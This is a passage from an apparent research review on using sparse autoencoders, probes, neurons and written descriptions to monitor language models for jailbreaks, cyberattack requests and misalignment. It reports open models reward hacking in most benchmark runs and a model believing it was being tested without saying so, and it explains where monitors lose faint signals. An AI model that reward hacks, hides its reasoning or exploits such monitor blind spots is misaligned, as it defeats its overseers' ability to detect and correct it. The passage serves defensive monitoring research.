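The error term is partly systematic. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) used a linear map to predict it from $x$ for public Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 dictionaries. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the dictionary, and typically about half. Dictionaries therefore tend to miss some of the same directions across many tokens. Larger dictionaries also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

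They then trained one new dictionary on the part of the error that the linear map predicted and another on the remainder. The first left 54% of its target's variance unexplained and the second left 59%, and the first had latents that were easier to describe. So some of the error consists of features the original dictionary could have learned. O'Neill and colleagues found further support for this in their medical dictionaries, whose errors were smaller and less linearly predictable than Gemma Scope's.

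Training larger dictionaries probably won't eliminate the rest. In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied, the part that the linear map couldn't predict stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew at a fixed L0. A better encoder hardly reduced it either. They suggest adding a small dense channel to the code, a few numbers that are always present and record directions the sparse part fails to learn. That would protect any probe that reads those directions, but the designer has to choose them in advance.

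### Unusual activations as an alarm

A large reconstruction error might also warn of a new threat before anyone has labeled it. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) trains a non-sparse autoencoder only on safe inputs and treats a high reconstruction error as a sign of attack. This autoencoder compresses a short list of safety-related scores, one per layer, instead of the full activation, so it still depends on a known safety concept.

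Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine the error with how unusual the active latents are:

$$F(x)=\frac{\|x-\hat x\|_2^2}{s}+\sum_i z_i\log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}.$$

Here $s$ is the median squared error on the training data, and $p_i$ is how often latent $i$ was active there. Each unit of strength adds 9.2 to the score for a latent active on one token in 10,000, and 2.2 for a latent active on one in ten.

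In a small model trained on stories without typos, putting a typo in half the words raised the average score from 528 to 569. In Llama 3.1 8B, successful jailbreaks activated more latents overall at the last token of the prompt than failed ones did. Of the 100 latents most correlated with success, successful jailbreaks activated 10.2 on average and failed ones 5.3.

The jailbreak result is weaker evidence for an alarm than it looks. Suresh and colleagues used success labels to choose those 100 latents, and the comparison with failed jailbreaks doesn't show how often ordinary prompts would set off the alarm. They also used only L1 dictionaries, because the number of active latents in a TopK dictionary never changes. The typo experiment shows that the score measures how unfamiliar an input is rather than how dangerous it is.

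A weak signal may not affect the alarm. Suppose the squared error is usually around 80, with a standard deviation of 20 between tokens. Losing the strong threat feature raises the error by 1.25 standard deviations, and losing the weak one raises it by 0.07. A probe trained on $e$ with labels could easily find the weak signal. Without labels, an alarm based on the size of $e$ will catch only threats that disturb the activation a lot. Muhamed and colleagues make the related objection that the error can't distinguish one kind of rare concept from another.

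### Testing on a threat left out of training

A team can estimate how well these methods handle unknown threats by treating a known threat as unknown. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) ran a similar test on images, training dictionaries with and without pictures of tench, a kind of fish, and looking for latents that detected tench. Leaving the pictures out changed TopK dictionaries more than ReLU ones, and the paper suggests that dictionaries may be able to detect concepts they never saw in training. However, the paper used tench pictures to choose the latents, which a monitor couldn't do for a threat nobody has seen.

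For a language model, the team could extend the last section's held-out comparison by leaving a whole threat, such as reward hacking, out of the dictionary's training text, labels and task prior. After training, it would use reward-hacking labels to fit probes on $x$ and on each dictionary's $\hat x$. The probes would show what information about reward hacking each loss had kept without training on that threat. The team should repeat the test with several dissimilar threats, since a dictionary trained with fraud labels may do well on phishing for reasons that wouldn't help with sabotage.

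## What does preservation cost, and does a monitor need a dictionary?

Making a dictionary keep a safety signal can worsen its reconstruction, increase the number of active latents or make the latents harder to read. A monitor can avoid all three problems by reading the raw activation, as Google's monitors for Gemini do. Accepting them makes sense only if the dictionary does something a probe on raw activations can't.

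### The cost in readable latents

Mencattini and colleagues measure how far a dictionary's latents mix concepts. They compare each latent's direction $d_i$ with the true concept directions $v_\ell$, which researchers know only for artificial data, and call the result polysemanticity:

$$P=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(1-\max_\ell\,\cos^2(d_i,v_\ell)\Big).$$

A latent that points along a single concept contributes 0. A latent that mixes two perpendicular concepts equally has a squared cosine of 1/2 with each, so it contributes 0.5. An equal mixture of ten contributes 0.9. $P$ doesn't measure coverage, so a dictionary with no latent for harmful intent can still have a perfect score of 0.

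With L0 as the rate $R$ and MSE as the distortion $D$, the lowest rate that satisfies limits on the other two quantities is

$$R^*(D_0,P_0)=\min\{R \,:\, D\le D_0,\; P\le P_0\}.$$

Tightening the limit on $P$ can only rule out dictionaries, so the lowest rate among those that remain can't go down. The same argument works for any of the three quantities and needs no assumptions about the data. It also works for a fourth limit, such as a maximum loss of safety signal. Adding that limit can't improve the best achievable rate, distortion or polysemanticity, but we can't tell from this argument how much worse they get, if at all.

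To put numbers on the trade-off, Mencattini and colleagues assume that concepts have perpendicular directions of length 1 and are either fully present or absent. If every latent stands for one concept, and is active only when that concept is present, then

$$D+R=\text{the average number of concepts present}.$$

Each concept present in a token either uses one active latent, adding 1 to the rate, or is missed, adding 1 to the squared error. If tokens contain 50 concepts on average, a single-concept dictionary with an L0 of 32 misses 18 of them.

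A latent that stands for two concepts can do better, because it removes two units of error for one unit of rate. Suppose a dictionary has only two latents for three concepts: violent wording, harmful intent and chemistry. Violent wording and harmful intent occur together on 30% of inputs, and each occurs without the other on 5%. Chemistry occurs alone on 30%, and the remaining 30% contain none of the three. An input therefore contains one concept on average.

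| The two latents | Rate | Distortion | $P$ | Harmful intent kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wording; harmful intent | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 100% |
| Harmful intent; chemistry | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0 | 100% |
| Merged latent, active when both are present; chemistry | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 86% |
| Merged latent, active on all harmful intent; chemistry | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 100% |

The third dictionary has the lowest rate and ties for the lowest distortion, so ordinary training would favour it. But it loses harmful intent whenever a request is politely worded. A single-concept dictionary with a distortion of 0.10 or less would need a third latent and a rate of at least 0.90.

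Requiring the dictionary to keep all harmful intent gives the fourth row, which raises the rate by only 0.05. A probe for harmful intent would work perfectly on its reconstructions. An auditor would have more trouble, because the merged latent also adds violent wording to the reconstruction of polite requests. Giving harmful intent its own latent, with no mixing elsewhere, raises the distortion to at least 0.30. In this example, keeping the signal readable is harder than just keeping it, though the numbers would change with other probabilities.

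Whether merging two concepts into one latent reduces the error depends on how often they occur together. If chemistry is already represented, merging violent wording into the latent for harmful intent reduces the error when more than half of harmful requests contain violent wording. This can happen even if the two are uncorrelated, for example if 60% of all inputs contain violent wording. By the same rule, a threat that occurs on one token in 10,000 would never merge into the latent for a concept that occurs on one in 100, because it could be present for at most 1% of that concept's occurrences, so the dictionary would omit the threat.

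Mencattini and colleagues conclude that reducing polysemanticity without raising the rate or distortion requires different training data, which here could mean adding politely worded harmful requests until they outnumber the violent ones. But their conclusion applies to the best possible dictionaries, and real ones fall short. Deshpande's loss protected readouts better at the same L0 without worsening reconstruction, so ordinary training must not have produced the best possible dictionary.

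### Measuring the cost in practice

Nobody knows the true concepts in a real model, so researchers use substitutes for $P$. Mencattini and colleagues checked nine measures from *SAEBench* on published dictionaries for Gemma. They took pairs in which one dictionary had a lower L0 and a lower error, and expected that dictionary to have the less readable latents. For TopK dictionaries, the measure based on probes with a few latents contradicted that expectation in 35% of pairs, the lowest rate of any measure. The automated interpretability score, for which a language model describes a latent and then predicts when it will be active, contradicted it in 89%.

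This test is stricter than the theorem justifies, because the theorem compares the best dictionaries under each pair of limits, while the test compares individual dictionaries. A badly trained dictionary can be worse than another on all three quantities, and a measure that correctly detected this would be marked wrong under the test. The results do show that the measures disagree, so a team that adds a safety term to its loss should use more than one measure to check for damage to the latents.

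Readable latents may not be useful, either. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 dictionaries across three language models, five designs and six sparsity levels. They compared the automated interpretability score with how well the latents could steer the model. To steer, they added a latent's direction to the activation, and a language model judged whether the output expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

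The rank correlation between interpretability and steering performance was 0.298, so the more interpretable of two dictionaries was also better at steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The relationship was strongest at an L0 of about 50 and absent at 520 and above. Wang and colleagues then selected the latents that most changed how confidently the model predicted the next token. These steered much better, but among them the correlation with interpretability was about zero. This is only indirect evidence about monitoring, because it comes from steering, but it suggests that an interpretability score can't replace a test of the task itself.

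### Monitors that read activations directly

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Google has since deployed similar probes in Gemini products. The main difficulty was handling long prompts. They trained the probes on short prompts, but users can submit whole code repositories, and the long test prompts had up to about a million tokens. The table shows some of Google's own results. The last column combines nine error rates, with most weight on false alarms on ordinary traffic.

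| Method | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Red-team attacks missed | False alarms on long prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

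The attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. The selected probe applies these weights within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest-scoring window, so the rest of a long document doesn't dilute the score of a short attack. This change reduced the share of long attacks missed from 88% to 3% without any new features or long training prompts. Training the attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times the resources. In this case, the activations already contained the signal, but the original probe combined them poorly.

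In the main results of Kramár and colleagues, the selected probe had a higher weighted error than both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%), which doesn't support their caption's claim that their probes perform better than language models. The better argument for the probe is that it is nearly as accurate at a tiny fraction of the cost and works well in combination with a language model. When Flash handled the 8% of prompts for which the probe's output was least certain, the combined error was lower than either had alone, although the error bars were wide. Rewritten attacks remain a problem for both.

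Probes can also detect what a model is doing. In *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, found a direction by taking a difference of averages on simple synthetic code examples. This direction also accompanied reward hacking in realistic agent tasks. In Goodfire's own tests, its probes caught cases that language models missed when reading the agent's written reasoning, and the probes generalized well beyond their training data.

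Goodfire also found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) and three benchmarks, using a broad definition that includes copying a remembered solution. These percentages measure how often the models cheated, not how accurate the probes were. When cheating is this common, false alarms matter much less than they do for a monitor of rare attacks.

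Goodfire checked what the direction meant by searching internet text for the passages that activated it most. These included one about computers built to do well on speed tests and another about a program that cheated by hiding information in an image. People interpret a dictionary's latents in much the same way, so they can explain a probe's direction similarly without a dictionary. This also avoids the risk that most of the probe's signal is in the dictionary's error term, as it was for the reward-hacking probe for Qwen3-8B.

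Both companies' results show that a monitor can work well without a dictionary, but the comparisons above don't include one, so they can't establish that a dictionary would have done worse.

### What a dictionary adds

A probe detects only the behaviour it was trained to detect, so someone has to suspect that behaviour and collect labelled examples first. A dictionary trained on ordinary text gives an auditor thousands of candidate concepts before anyone suspects a particular behaviour. The auditor can look for latents that are unexpectedly active when a model takes a test, for example, or that become more active after fine-tuning.

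A dictionary can also show that a probe is using the wrong cue. The DeepMind team found from its latents that only its harmless prompts contained questions. A highly accurate probe would have given the team no reason to suspect this. Searching for text that activates the probe might have revealed the same thing, but if a probe mixes several cues, the search could return a confusing set of passages. Latents can separate the cues if the dictionary has learned them separately.

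The best evidence for using latents as the detector itself comes from a privacy filter. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a system that finds names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to the Japanese company's AI agents. The team could not train on customers' private data, so it trained on synthetic messages and tested on real ones. The detector ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model working alongside the main one, and used a dictionary of 32,768 latents trained on English and Japanese text.

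Probes on the latents found more of the private data in real messages than probes on raw activations, including attention probes, and Rakuten deployed the detector. The latent probes' advantage was larger on real messages than on synthetic ones. DeepMind had hoped for this generalisation in detecting harmful intent but didn't find it.

Goodfire suggests several reasons for the difference. The shift from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than in earlier studies. The dictionary had 8 latents per activation dimension instead of the more usual 32, which may have kept it from splitting concepts too finely. The probes classified individual tokens instead of whole prompts. Much of the text was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support. In a test on only English text from the training distribution, the latents had no advantage.

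The choice of classifier might also have favored the latents. The main probes used decision trees, which split on one coordinate at a time, and a single latent is more meaningful than a single coordinate of an activation. However, Goodfire also tried logistic regression on the raw activations and found that trees worked better, so the choice of classifier can't easily explain the whole gap.

The dictionary was the best basis for a probe on this task, but a small fine-tuned language model marked the exact boundaries of private data just as well, and did better when partial matches counted. The dictionary's advantage over fine-tuning is that a company can add more probes to the same latents at little extra cost. Goodfire also argues that readable latents help confirm that a probe isn't relying on a false cue, but reports no results on this.

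Private data is also easier to detect than deception. Phone numbers, for example, are visible in the text and common in ordinary web text, so a dictionary is likely to learn the relevant features. The result is good evidence that latents can generalise better, but weak evidence that they keep rare or faint signals.

### Using the model's own neurons

Recent work suggests that an auditor may not need to train a dictionary to get a list of readable features. A neuron in a model's feed-forward layer adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. A dictionary latent contributes to a reconstruction in the same way, but a neuron is already part of the model. Researchers turned to dictionaries partly because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things.

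Cammarata disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, if a neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. He acknowledges that these figures depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation one considers. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons in Llama-3.1-8B add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. One neuron contributes the name "John" both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in an unrelated prompt about who wrote the Gospel of John. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

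*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, applied neurons to safety tasks. It selected them without labelled examples, using the passages that activated them, automated descriptions and their effects on the output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Neurons are therefore a reasonable first detector for a threat that has no labelled examples yet, but a trained probe should usually replace them once examples exist.

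The neurons of one layer together reproduce exactly what that layer adds. But an auditor can't read all of them on every token, and so has to ignore the weak ones. To test how much this loses, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, set the weakest 92.2% of the expert-layer neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to zero. The model's next-token loss rose by only 2.9%.

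That is a good result for a method with no dictionary training, but an average over all text can hide the loss of a weak signal of harm spread over many neurons. Tigges and colleagues also report that short descriptions predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron will be active in a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which is much easier to rule out than text about a closely related subject.

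### Descriptions in words

Another alternative is to replace the list of latents with a written description. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model under study. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other to rebuild the activation from those words. The researchers train both copies with reinforcement learning to reduce the reconstruction error.

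Anthropic used this method before it released Claude Opus 4.6. The descriptions helped reveal cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and the team supported these findings with other methods. On a benchmark where AI agents have to work out what is wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with access to the descriptions did better than the baselines and could succeed even without the misaligned model's training data.

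A written description can express how concepts relate, which a list of active latents can't, but it is still a compressed message trained for reconstruction. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 100-token description can carry at most about 1,660 bits, and readable text carries far fewer because most of it is predictable. If mentioning a faint sign of deception hardly improves the reconstruction, training does little to encourage mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also note that nothing in the training explicitly rewards faithful explanations. A description can therefore leave out a signal or mention something that isn't there, and fluent prose may make either mistake harder to notice. Writing a description for every token would also take far too much computation for a live monitor, so the method is better suited to investigations.

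Anthropic's priorities now favour this kind of practical use. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but now concentrates on detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that newer models can reason more without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so monitors that read only text may miss more. This makes signals inside the activation more valuable, but it isn't a reason to prefer dictionaries to probes.

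### When does a lost signal matter?

If a monitor uses the latents or the reconstruction as its detector, it misses cases when the dictionary loses the signal. This failure is also the easiest to discover, because the team already has the labels it needs to compare the detector with a probe on $x$. If the probe on $x$ does better on new kinds of data, the team can use it instead. Adding a special training loss to the dictionary makes sense here only if the latents have some other advantage, such as the better generalisation in the Rakuten test.

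When auditors use a dictionary to explain alarms from a probe on $x$, any signal the dictionary loses affects only what happens after the alarm. Suppose the probe catches 90% of harmful requests, but in 30% of those alarms the signal is in the error term. If auditors dismiss every alarm whose latents look harmless, the whole system catches only 63% of harmful requests. Showing auditors the error term's share of the score would prevent many of these dismissals, but a dictionary that kept more of the signal would still be better, because auditors could see more of what triggered the alarm.

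Searching for unknown behaviour is different because there is no probe to compare with, and nobody finds out what the search missed. The search can tolerate many random misses. If a latent responds to only 5% of the occurrences of some behaviour, and the behaviour occurs 100 times in the transcripts, the chance of at least one response is over 99%, provided that the occurrences are independent. But if the signal is always below the dictionary's threshold, the latent never responds, however often the behaviour occurs. A training loss that makes a dictionary keep a little of many signals would therefore be more useful for this search than one that keeps a few known signals perfectly. Auditors can also search with neurons and written descriptions, which may miss different things.
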